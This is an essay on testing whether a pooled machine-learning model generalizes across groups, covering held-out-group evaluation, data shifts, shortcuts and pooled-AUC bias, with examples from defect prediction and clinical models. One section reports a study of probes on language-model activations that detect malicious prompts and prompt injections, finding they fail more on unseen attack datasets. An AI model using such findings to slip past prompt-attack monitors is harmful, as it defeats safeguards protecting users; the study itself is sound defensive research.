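# Testing whether one learned model works across many different datasets

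## What it means for one model to work across many groups

A predictor is a model that uses measurements of a case to estimate an outcome, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis or whether a change to a program will introduce a bug. Researchers fit it to past cases with known outcomes. One hospital or software project often has too few of these, so researchers combine records from many, fit a single model to the combined data, and describe it as working for every hospital or project. That description can mean several things, and each needs its own test.

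Suppose a company with forty software projects wants one model to predict bugs in all of them. For every past change to the code, its engineers record inputs (how many files the change touched, how much code it added or deleted, how long the files were beforehand) and a label, which is 1 if the change turned out to introduce a bug and 0 if it did not. Changes with label 1 are the positive examples. A learning algorithm finds a rule that links inputs to labels, and the rule gives each new change a score between 0 and 1, where higher means riskier. The changes from one project form a *group*, a set of examples that share an origin. In other fields, a group might be the examples from one hospital, laboratory, person or dataset. A *pooled model* is one model trained on the combined data of several groups.

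Companies act on such scores. Meta built the Diff Risk Score to estimate how likely a code change is to cause an incident in its live services, so that engineers could keep releasing low-risk changes when the company used to freeze large parts of its code. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports 19 uses for its risk tools and more than 10,000 changes that engineers released during one partner event in 2024 and that a freeze would have blocked.

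A single defect prediction model is appealing partly because new projects have no bug history to learn from and rebuilding a model for every project takes work. In *Towards Generalizing Defect Prediction Models*, Zhang (2016) also hopes that a general model will help reveal a general relationship between measurements of code and defects. A model could easily meet the practical needs without revealing such a relationship.

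Pooling also requires the groups to measure the same things. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Software Defect Prediction*, compared 16 kinds of bug predictor on 36 datasets. They dropped four of those datasets from their cross-project tests because the four fell into two pairs with no inputs in common.

### Label rate, accuracy, AUC and calibration

The *label rate* is the share of examples that are positive. If 30 of 1,000 changes introduced a bug, the label rate is 3%. *Accuracy* is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly, so a model that gets 950 of 1,000 right has an accuracy of 95%.

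Accuracy is close to useless when positive labels are very rare. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe the research behind Meta's score. In their test data, about 0.17% of changes caused an incident, so a model that never flagged anything would be more than 99.8% accurate and catch no incidents. They instead ranked the changes by risk and counted how many of the harmful ones fell in the riskiest 5%, 10% and 50%.

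*AUC* (short for "area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks examples across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With an AUC of 0.8, a random buggy change gets a higher score than a random clean change 80 times in 100. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the model tends to score negatives above positives. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a review by Yao and Shepperd in which 16 of 33 studies contained at least one result worse than random.

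AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 changes a 20% chance of being buggy, about 20 of them turn out to be buggy. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. When Peng and colleagues compared the two over all their combinations of predictor and dataset, the correlation between AUC and calibration error was −0.26, so better ranking was only weakly associated with better calibration. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) found that DeepJIT, a neural-network bug predictor, had an average gap of 35% between its predicted and observed rates on one project's data and 33% on another's.

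How much calibration matters depends on how the predictions are used. Abreu and colleagues rebalanced their training data to five harmless changes for every harmful one, when the real ratio was several hundred to one. The raw probabilities of harm from such a model would presumably be far too high. But the model can still rank changes well, which is all that's needed to hold back the riskiest 5%. By contrast, a doctor who tells a patient "your risk is 20%" needs a calibrated probability.

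### Three claims that people confuse

Suppose the company's pooled model scores well and somebody announces that it works across projects. They might be making any of three claims, none of which is a good substitute for another. The familiar-group claim is that the model works on new changes from the projects that supplied its training data. The new-group claim is that it works on projects that supplied none. The same-relationship claim is that bugs arise in the same way everywhere, so the same relationship between inputs and outcome holds inside every project.

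The familiar-group claim is the easiest to support. The team trains on some examples from every group and tests on the rest. The examples are usually split at random, which gives weak evidence for any broader claim. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that the two halves of a random split of a large dataset differ only by chance. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the two halves "independent", since both come from the same source. Splitting by date is a harder test. Abreu and colleagues trained on changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested on changes from July to October 2023, which is closer to how Meta would use the model.

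Even for familiar groups, an overall score is not enough to support a claim that a model works on every one. Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues (2015) assembled about 352,000 changes from 11 open-source projects for *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models*. Mozilla supplies 28% of the changes and Rhino, a JavaScript engine, less than 1%. A pooled model could fail completely on Rhino and barely change the overall score, so the claim needs a separate score for each project.

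To support a claim that a model works on new groups, the test data must come from whole groups left out of training. People often make the claim without this test. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues built a predictor of risky changes for Amazon's Prime Video and also tried the method on public data from 14 Apache projects. They criticise earlier models that were shown to work only within a single dataset, and they conclude that their choice of inputs works across programming languages and organisations. But they trained and tested within each dataset separately, using ten-fold cross-validation. Their results support the claim that the same inputs and algorithm, fitted afresh to each dataset, do well on both. They did not test a single model on both datasets, or any model on a code base absent from training, although they intend the method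 to be used on new code bases.

Abreu and colleagues did run such a test. They trained Meta's best model on changes from one organisation in the company, then applied it to another whose code did not overlap. Holding back the 5% of changes it rated riskiest there would have caught 21.9% of 160 incidents, compared with 11.9% for the simpler model already in use and 26.2% for the same model in the organisation it was trained on. This is evidence that the model can work on a new group, but it covers only one, in the same company with the same tools and review process.

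A model's performance on familiar groups is a poor predictor of its performance on new ones. Kamei and colleagues trained a model on each of their 11 projects and tested it on each of the others. A model's AUC on its own project had almost no correlation (0.036) with its typical AUC on the others. The model trained on Bugzilla, a bug-tracking program, reached 0.75 on Bugzilla but 0.38 on Maven-2, a build tool, which is worse than random ranking. Training on several projects at once helped a good deal. However, *Multi-stage Dynamic Selection for Cross-Project Defect Prediction* (Avelino, Junior and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that many of the leading cross-project methods do not significantly beat trivial predictors.

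Deciding how many new groups are enough means judging which groups the claim covers. Collins and colleagues argue that a model's performance will vary between places and periods, so nobody can prove it permanently valid.

The same-relationship claim is more about the world than about the model, and good predictions do not establish it. It means that P(Y | X, G) = P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X the inputs and G the group, so once the inputs are known, the group adds no information about the outcome. The evidence has to come from within the groups. Researchers can fit the relationship separately in each project and compare the direction and size of each input's effect. They can also add the project each change came from as an input to the model and check whether its predictions improve. If they do, either the relationship differs between projects or the inputs omit something that does.

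A pooled model can predict well in new groups even if the relationship it describes differs from group to group. For example, if longer files are much more likely to contain bugs in some software projects and only slightly more likely in others, a rule somewhere in between may predict tolerably well in all of them. That would be good enough for a company that wants a warning system, but it would mislead a researcher who reads the rule as a finding about how bugs arise.

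### How groups differ

According to Debray and colleagues, groups of patients can differ in their characteristics, their baseline risk, and the effects of the predictors. The same differences occur in software, and they cause different kinds of problems.

The mix of cases can change while the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same, as when a model trained on young patients is applied to older ones. This is called covariate shift. In the data of Kamei and colleagues, the median change in Columba, an email program, touches files that average 77 lines, compared with 2,524 in the image editor Gimp. The largest value in the Columba data is 1,371, so a model trained on Columba has to extrapolate to score most Gimp changes. Its AUC on Gimp is 0.47. The long files probably contribute to this low score, as do other differences between the projects. AUC can also fall even when the model's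 rule is correct, if the cases in the new group are more alike and therefore harder to rank.

**Label rates.** Among the same 11 projects, the share of changes that introduced a bug runs from 5% in Mozilla to 44% in Rhino. Suppose that buggy changes look the same in two projects and clean changes look the same too, and that only the proportions differ (label shift). Then a model's AUC is the same in both, because AUC compares one positive with one negative and takes no account of how many there are of each. Calibration breaks, though. By Bayes' rule,

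odds of a bug given the inputs = (how much more typical the inputs are of buggy changes than of clean ones) × (odds of a bug in that project).

If a change deserves a score of 50% in a project with a 10% label rate, an identical change deserves about 8% in a project with a 1% label rate. Strictly speaking, this violates the claim that the relationship between inputs and risk is the same in every group, since equal inputs imply unequal risks. Many people would accept a looser version, in which the baseline can vary between groups as long as the inputs raise or lower the risk by the same factor everywhere, so it helps to ask which version someone means.

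**Concept shift** means that the same inputs imply a different risk in different groups, for reasons beyond a difference in the baseline. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example in which a sepsis model does well at the hospital that developed it and badly at a second one. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently, so they apply the standard correction of giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new hospital's. It barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings at each, and the same reading implies a different risk of sepsis. The remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

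Labels can cause the same problem. When doctors adopted a new official definition of sepsis, a different set of patients counted as having it. In software, Kamei and colleagues label changes with an algorithm that traces each bug fix back to the change that probably caused the bug, while Meta's experts identify the cause of each incident by hand. Two projects that label changes differently may appear to have different bugs.

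How often the relationship between inputs and outcome changes seems to depend on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that in images usually only the inputs change, because people label pictures consistently, whereas in tables of measurements the relationship often changes too, because the tables omit variables that matter. Hospital records and code metrics are both tables of this kind. For example, if careful testing prevents bugs but nobody records how carefully each project tests, the same code metrics will seem to carry more risk in some projects than in others. Real groups also tend to differ in several ways at once, and Butler and colleagues consider such joint shifts the usual case in healthcare.

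### Spurious universal models

These differences can give a pooled model a misleadingly good overall score. A *spurious universal model* is a pooled model that scores well overall but either fits the relationship in no single group or works by recognising where each example came from.

In the first form, the model is a compromise between the different relationships in the training data. It overestimates the risk in some projects and underestimates it in others, and because these errors offset each other, the model may look well calibrated overall. In a bad case, an input raises the risk in one group and lowers it in another, and the pooled model shows no effect.

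The other form relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the pooled data only because of how the data were collected. Suppose we pool Rhino, where 44% of changes are buggy, with Mozilla, where 5% are. Any input that identifies the project, such as the programming language, lets the model give every Rhino change the same high score and every Mozilla change the same low score. Its overall AUC will be respectable, since most of the buggy changes in an evenly mixed sample come from Rhino. But within either project it cannot tell buggy changes from clean ones, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. In medical images, the mark of a particular scanner can be a shortcut in the same way if one hospital supplied most of the sick patients.

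Testing on new groups tends to expose a shortcut, because a new project usually contains no source the model has seen before. It is less reliable at detecting a compromise, which can have much the same mediocre fit on a new project as on all the others.

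## Deciding what counts as a group and holding whole groups out

Researchers usually test a pooled model on new groups with *held-out-group evaluation*. They train on all groups but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every group has been the test set. Machine-learning papers often call this leave-one-dataset-out, and medical statisticians call it internal-external cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers shuffle all the examples, split them into, for example, five equal parts called folds, and test on each fold a model trained on the other four. Held-out-group evaluation is a variant in which each fold is a whole group.

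For the company with forty software projects, the full procedure would be:

1. Decide what will be new when the model is in use (a project, a person, a hospital, a period) and make that the group.
2. Merge groups that are really one group under two names.
3. Remove examples that appear in more than one group.
4. Set one project aside. Using only the other 39, fit everything the model needs: the scaling of the inputs, the rule for filling in missing values, the selection of inputs, the settings of the learning algorithm and the model itself. To choose the settings, run an inner loop that holds out each of the 39 in turn, and keep the settings that do best on the projects left out of it.
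5. Score the resulting model on the project set aside, and record that project's results separately.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until every project has been the test project.
7. Train the model for actual use on all forty projects, with the same recipe.

The forty models from step 4 exist only for the test. The procedure evaluates the method used to build the model, which is why Collins and colleagues insist on repeating every model-building step in each round. They prefer this to permanently setting aside one region or hospital because it lets the final model use all the data and gives a result for every group. Their example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. Its developers trained on eight UK regions and tested on the ninth, repeating this until each region had been held out once, and the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

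With forty projects, the inner loop takes 40 × 39 = 1,560 fits for each candidate setting, so ten settings need 15,600. If that is too much computation, a team can hold out the inner projects in five batches, which reduces the total to 200 fits per setting and still never splits a project between training and test.

### Choosing, merging and cleaning the groups

The right group depends on the intended use. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three medical cases. A model that diagnoses new patients needs a test on people absent from training. If the model follows a known patient over time, that patient's earlier records can be used for training and later ones for testing. If the model will move to another clinic, the test has to hold out whole clinics. This also holds out those clinics' patients, unless some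 of them also attended a clinic used for training.

Datasets with different names can have the same origin. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) merged three pairs of public databases of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) because each pair had a shared origin, which left five sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts, which are inputs written to make a language model do something it should refuse. Two of the datasets contained attempts to extract a password under identical instructions, so Fomin merged the smaller (114 examples) into the larger.

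How far to merge datasets into groups depends on what "new" is meant to cover. Fomin's data include two datasets of plainly harmful requests. When one was held out and the other stayed in training, the detector classified 71.1% of such requests correctly. When the whole category was held out, accuracy fell to 44.6%. The first figure applies to a new dataset of a familiar kind of prompt, and the second to an unfamiliar kind. A claim that a detector works on "new attacks" could mean either.

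Datasets can also share examples. Fomin found that 10.5% of the examples had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts. When one of those datasets is the test set, the copies remain in the training data, so the held-out scores are slightly too high. Fomin expects that removing the copies would widen the gap between ordinary and held-out results. Leinonen and colleagues could not check whether one person's recordings appeared more than once, because four of their five sources had no patient identifiers.

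### Why a random split answers a different question

Saeb and colleagues give an example in which a study records the walking speed of two healthy people (1 and 0.4 metres per second) and two people with Parkinson's disease (0.6 and 0.2), ten times each. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, since one healthy person walks more slowly than one of the patients. Yet a random split of the forty records gives 100% accuracy, because the model learns to recognise the four people. For example, it trains on nine records at 0.4 labelled "healthy" and correctly labels the tenth. If the researchers hold out whole people instead, accuracy is roughly 50%.

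The same effect appeared in real data, in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking and climbing up or down stairs. The task was to name the activity from 2.56 seconds of sensor readings. With a random split, the error rate was about 2% even with only two people in the data, so two people seemed to be enough. When all the data from the test people was held out of training, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with all 30.

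To find out what drives the difference, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients with the formula

y = aβ + bu + cv + dε

Here y is one measurement from one record, β is +1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, u is a quirk of the person that is the same in all their records, v is noise that changes from record to record, and ε is a small term for the measurement itself. When there were few people, making the quirks larger (raising b) left the random-split error almost unchanged but sharply raised the error on held-out people. Because the data were simulated, the researchers could also generate ten new people and measure the true error. The held-out-person estimate was close to the true error, while the random-split estimate was far too low. The difference between the two estimates shrank as the number of people grew, since many people are harder to memorise than a few, but it remained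 at 32 people.

Saeb and colleagues found that 28 of 62 papers using phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes made the mistake of splitting by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in those papers and 13% in the ones that held out people. The papers tackled different tasks, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure the bias, but it fits the experiments. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, a later review of a similar field, found that only 1 of 42 studies tested its model on external data, so practice may not have improved much.

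### The dispute over holding out whole people

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) was published alongside the Saeb et al. paper and contains the views of two of its reviewers and a reply. In it, Max Little argues that holding out people can be the wrong thing to do.

Cross-validation theory assumes that all examples are independent draws from one distribution. Little points out that data can satisfy this assumption and still cluster by person. This happens, for example, if each record is generated by picking a person at random and then drawing from that person's own range of values. A random split then gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as the theory requires, but a split by person does not. Little found this pattern in voice recordings used to monitor Parkinson's disease. Successive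 records from one person were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average), but the voice feature that Little examined had a different distribution in every left-out person than in everyone else.

The argument is sound for a fixed set of people, because a random split mimics the case where next month's records come from the same patients. But a diagnostic tool is used on new patients, and each new patient is a new cluster. Little's finding that every person differed from the rest is then a reason to hold people out, because the same mismatch will occur in use. For diagnosis, Saeb and colleagues seem to me to have the stronger argument.

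Little's other objections are harder to dismiss. Removing a person may remove the only examples of some part of the pattern, so the model underfits and the held-out score is too low. With few people, the scores also vary widely. Holding people out also doesn't remove a bias that runs through the whole study. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can pass the test by detecting age, and readers may trust the result because the researchers used the approved split. Little suggests running both kinds of split and treating a large difference between the scores as a sign that the model identifies people. The researchers should then find and fix the cause.

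Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agrees that changing the split can measure such a bias but cannot remove it. He still holds that in a clinical application the intended use should dictate the split. In his formal argument, the outcome depends on the inputs X and on a nuisance variable Z, such as the person's identity. If the model will be used on new people, the error to estimate is an average over new values of Z, so each person's data must be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For a prognosis about a known patient, Z is fixed, and the same person belongs in both sets. He also describes a way to handle a bias like the one in Little's age example. Older people move more in brain scanners, which blurs the images, so a model that estimates age from scans might be detecting movement. The researchers on one such project tested their model on a subset of people chosen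 so that age and movement were uncorrelated.

In their reply, Saeb and colleagues say that with a small random split one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of the patient's nose. They add that a random split is wrong even for monitoring a known patient, because it lets the model train on data from the patient's future. They concede that holding people out doesn't guarantee an unbiased score, since researchers who keep looking at the test results will adjust their methods to fit those results.

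Some researchers report results from both a random split and a split by group. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three samples each, treats the random split as too optimistic and the split by animal as too pessimistic. The two results give a reasonable range, but performance on a new animal is probably near the lower end, because the split by animal matches the intended use and its main drawback is that each model trains on only 22 of the 24 animals.

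### How close each design comes to the truth

Researchers can measure whether held-out-group estimates are too pessimistic. Leinonen and colleagues did so with models trained to detect 16 diagnoses and normal rhythm in 103,438 ECGs from their five sources. They set one source aside to represent a new hospital. Using the other four, they forecast the model's AUC in two ways, by ordinary cross-validation with four random folds and by holding out each of the four sources in turn. Then they trained on all four, measured the actual AUC on the fifth, and subtracted it from each forecast. They repeated this with each source as the new hospital, for four kinds of model.

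| Model | Random folds: average error | Random folds: spread | Held-out sources: average error | Held-out sources: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (neural network) | +0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer (neural network) | +0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | 0.033 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

A positive average error means that the forecast was too optimistic, and the spread is the standard deviation of the five errors. The AUC here is the average over the diagnoses. Random folds gave forecasts that were too optimistic for every model. Holding out sources removed nearly all of that bias, but it increased the spread for three of the four models. When bias and spread are combined into one error figure, holding out sources gave the more accurate forecast for all four models. The difference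 was tiny for the Transformer (0.045 against 0.048 for random folds) and large for XGBoost (0.026 against 0.076).

A held-out-group estimate is about right on average but may be far off for any particular hospital. The ResNet's forecasts typically missed by more than 0.1, which is a large error for an AUC. Five test sources also give only a rough estimate of the spread, and three of the five are Chinese. The Transformer's forecasts were somewhat pessimistic, as expected, because each trial model learns from three sources and the final model from four. Leinonen and colleagues warn that this pessimism could be serious with only two or three hospitals. They also say that random folds are the right choice when several hospitals build a model together for their own use.

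### Eighteen datasets of malicious and harmless prompts

Fomin's study shows how large the difference can be when a benchmark combines many datasets. Its benchmark draws on 18 datasets and has about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors are *probes*, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text). Fomin ran each prompt through the model, took the activations at the end of the user's message, and trained a logistic regression on them to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

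In ordinary five-fold cross-validation with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996. It was 0.997 on official test sets from the same datasets as the training data, but 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of at least 0.998 for each, while the held-out AUC was 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points. The cross-validation scores were too similar to help anyone choose between the models.

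Six datasets came with official test sets, which allows a comparison one dataset at a time:

| Dataset | Accuracy when training includes the dataset | Accuracy when it is held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

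The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the smallest gaps may mean little, but sampling differences can't easily explain the large ones. A dataset's difficulty also varies with the language model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts in InjecAgent, a held-out dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

After the merger, six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising any of these eleven is enough to label its prompts correctly. To check whether the activations make this possible, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. On the raw activations it was right 89.1%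 of the time, and guessing would give 5.6%. The detector could therefore have used dataset identity as a shortcut, but this test doesn't show whether it did.

To look for shortcuts inside the detector, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on any one dataset. The measure, *coefficient retention*, is

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

where w_j is the weight of feature j in a detector trained on all the datasets and w_j^(−i) is its weight when training leaves out dataset i. Suppose a feature has weight 2.0 in the full detector. Without dataset A its weight is 1.9, and without dataset B it is 0.1. Its retention is 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05, so nearly all of its weight comes from B. A value near 1 means that no single dataset matters much, and a negative value means that the weight changes sign.

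Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. A legitimate feature can also have low retention if only one dataset contains examples of the kind of attack it detects. When Fomin deleted the 14 features from the Llama detector, its AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

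Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including training the detector so that a rival classifier could not tell the datasets apart, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, giving more weight to small datasets, and balancing the two labels. The effects ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 1.75, which came from removing the 16 directions. That remedy raised accuracy on one held-out dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4, which suggests that the information about the dataset and the information about malice overlap. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, so a better version of one might do more.

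The single-label datasets explain only part of the gap. On five datasets with a fair mix of both labels, measured accuracy was still 12.5 points higher under ordinary cross-validation than under the held-out evaluation. The held-out figure may also mispredict performance in use. It will be too high if people made the benchmark's datasets in similar ways, and it could be too high or too low if none of them resembles real traffic.

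### Noise between random splits

Another weakness of random splits is that the result changes with the shuffle. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, measured this for programs that detect facial muscle movements, such as a raised brow, in video. Researchers in the field already hold out whole people, but they usually do so within one dataset and assign people to folds at random. Hinduja and colleagues randomly divided the people in a popular dataset, BP4D+, into three folds four separate times, and trained the same network each time.

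The main measure was F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the program finds, at a fixed cut-off. Averaged over twelve muscle movements, its 95% margin was ±0.065. For the rarest movement, F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 across folds. Reshuffling people changes how often a movement occurs in the test fold (between 2.8% and 8.7% of frames for one movement), and F1 is sensitive to that. AUC varied about half as much, with a margin of ±0.034.

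Hinduja and colleagues list 17 published methods for this dataset, from 2021 to 2026, with scores between 0.627 and 0.668. They conclude that the ranking of these methods is largely within the noise. I think they overstate this, because their margin describes a single fold and a single muscle movement, while the published scores are averages over three folds and twelve movements, and averages fluctuate less. Two methods tested on the same folds also share much of the random variation. Still, a gain of 0.01 from one random split is weak evidence, and researchers who use random splits should repeat them and report the variation.

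Hinduja and colleagues recommend holding out whole datasets, partly because this avoids a random split. They did so with five datasets and describe the results as more stable, which is true in that anyone who repeats the evaluation will get the same split. But the estimate isn't more precise, and the ECG results suggest it is less so, because a handful of datasets is a small sample of those a model might meet. The held-out results also varied by measure. For one movement, a tightening of the eyelids, AUC fell by an average of 0.027 on the held-out datasets and F1 by 0.386. The movement appears in 66% of frames in BP4D+ and 7% in a dataset of patients in pain, so the model's cut-off didn't carry over, although its ranking of frames largely did. Reporting only one of the two measures would have been misleading.

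### Three ways to get it wrong

Any choice that uses data from the held-out group turns that group into training data. The obvious case is picking the algorithm's settings by their held-out score and then reporting that score. Less obvious cases include scaling the inputs with an average that includes the held-out group, or moving the cut-off after seeing the test results. Fomin's detectors did best with cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.73 depending on the dataset, so tuning the cut-off on each held-out dataset could make the results look much better than those a user would get. Hinduja and colleagues avoided this by using one fixed cut-off and making every choice without data from the held-out dataset.

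It's easy to let held-out groups influence training or model selection by accident. For the language models other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose which layer's activations to use by looking at held-out accuracy. On Llama, average held-out accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers and positions tried, so this choice can matter a lot. The held-out figures for the other models are therefore probably a little too high, which would make the true gap larger than the reported one. In the ECG study, one hospital's records lacked a label for normal rhythm when the ECG was otherwise abnormal, so Leinonen and colleagues filled it in with a model trained on the other four sources. When that hospital was held out, some of its test labels therefore came from a model trained on the same sources as the model being tested. This affected only one of 17 labels, so the effect is likely small.

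The inner loop from step 4 prevents most of this, but few people run one. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, found that 7.11% of studies in its field reported tuning in a separate inner loop.

Suppose only one hospital records a certain diagnosis. If researchers hold that hospital out, the model never sees the diagnosis in training and cannot predict it. If they keep it in, no other hospital can test the prediction. Held-out-group evaluation therefore cannot test that label, and a claim that the model works across hospitals should exclude it. Leinonen and colleagues dealt with this in advance by keeping only labels that had at least 50 cases in at least four of their five sources. When a label was still missing from the training or test data in some round, they left it out of that round's score instead of counting it as absent from every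 patient, because patients may have a condition that nobody recorded.

The mirror image is a group that contains only one label. AUC compares positives with negatives, so it doesn't exist for such a group, and accuracy measures only one kind of error. (Labels that line up with sources also invite shortcuts, which a later section takes up.)

Held-out-group evaluation produces a different model for each group, and the models' scores are not on a common scale. The differences between the scales are not random, so a single AUC calculated from all the held-out predictions can be misleading.

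Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, work out the simplest case, in which each fold is a single example. Suppose there are 100 patients, 50 of them ill. If the test patient is ill, 49 of the remaining 99 are ill, or 49.5%. If the test patient is healthy, 50 of the 99 are ill, or 50.5%. A model that ignores all information about the patient and always predicts the average of its training labels gives every ill patient 0.495 and every healthy one 0.505, so its pooled AUC is 0, the worst possible. A model that predicts the negative of that average has a perfect AUC of 1, although it also uses no information about the patient.

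Real models' predictions also shift toward the average of their training data, especially when the signal is weak. Austin and colleagues trained logistic regression on purely random data, where an unbiased AUC would be 0.5, and the pooled leave-one-out AUC averaged 0.23. Random forests, whose predictions shift less, averaged 0.48. The researchers then corrected for the bias by removing from each training set one example with the opposite label to the test example. On 49 real datasets cut down to 50 examples each, this raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. The bias also affects tuning, because it lowers the scores of simple models more than those of complex ones and so makes researchers more likely to choose complex models.

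Holding out whole groups can make this much worse, because removing a group can change the label rate in the training data far more than removing one example. Suppose three software projects have 1,000 changes each, and 5%, 20% and 44% of the changes are buggy. A model tested on the buggiest project trains on the other two, where the average is 12.5%. The training average is 24.5% when the middle project is held out and 32% when the cleanest is. If each model only predicts its training average, the buggiest project gets the lowest scores and the cleanest gets the highest. The pooled AUC is about 0.26. Within each project the AUC is exactly 0.5, as it should be for a model that can't tell buggy changes from clean ones.

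The remedy is to calculate the AUC within each held-out group and then combine the results, using methods covered in the next section. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* compared this approach with pooling on simulated data with no signal. The pooled AUC fell well below 0.5, while the average of the separate AUCs stayed at 0.5. Varoquaux also warns against pooling across test sets, arguing that it breaks the independence between training and test data.

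Fomin's headline AUC of 0.912 is pooled in this way. Fomin gave the two labels equal total weight in training, which should remove much of the drift toward the average but doesn't put the scores of 17 detectors on one scale. Some of the 8.4-point gap could therefore come from the pooling. The accuracies for separate datasets don't have this problem and also show large gaps, so the conclusion holds even if the exact figure is wrong. Separate AUCs could be computed only for the six datasets with both labels, and they ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. For the others, one could hold out a malicious dataset and a harmless one together and have a single detector score both.

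## Measuring error in each group and estimating it for a new one

Held-out-group evaluation gives separate results for each group. A *per-group breakdown* is a table of these results, with one row for each hospital, software project or dataset. Researchers often leave it out. Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, reviewed 50 papers that built heart-disease prediction models from the data of several centres. Of these, 39 ignored the centres in their analysis, and only 9 gave the number of patients from each.

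*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (De Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) gives a full breakdown for a model that predicts how patients recover from a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, here from a burst aneurysm. A poor outcome means death or serious disability at least three months later. The model uses the patient's age, clinical condition on arrival and history of high blood pressure, the pattern of blood on the scan, and the size and location of the aneurysm. The data cover 11,931 patients from 14 trials and hospital registries, and the researchers held out each study in turn.

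| Held-out study | Patients | Poor outcome | AUC (95% interval) | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMASH | 327 | 35% | 0.52 (0.45–0.59) | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Leeds | 117 | 20% | 0.66 (0.52–0.79) | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| ISAT | 2,143 | 13% | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| IHAST | 1,000 | 13% | 0.71 (0.66–0.76) | 0.02 | 1.21 |
| Chicago | 75 | 40% | 0.73 (0.61–0.84) | 0.75 | 0.82 |
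| HHU | 60 | 18% | 0.75 (0.59–0.91) | −1.40 | 1.17 |
| EPO/Statin | 160 | 37% | 0.76 (0.68–0.84) | 0.55 | 1.02 |
| MASH | 1,484 | 27% | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Tirilazad | 3,552 | 18% | 0.76 (0.74–0.78) | −0.38 | 0.91 |
| Utrecht | 433 | 12% | 0.76 (0.68–0.83) | −1.03 | 0.89 |
| CONSCIOUS-1 | 413 | 21% | 0.78 (0.72–0.83) | −0.10 | 1.12 |
| D-SAT | 439 | 23% | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) | 0.21 | 1.24 |
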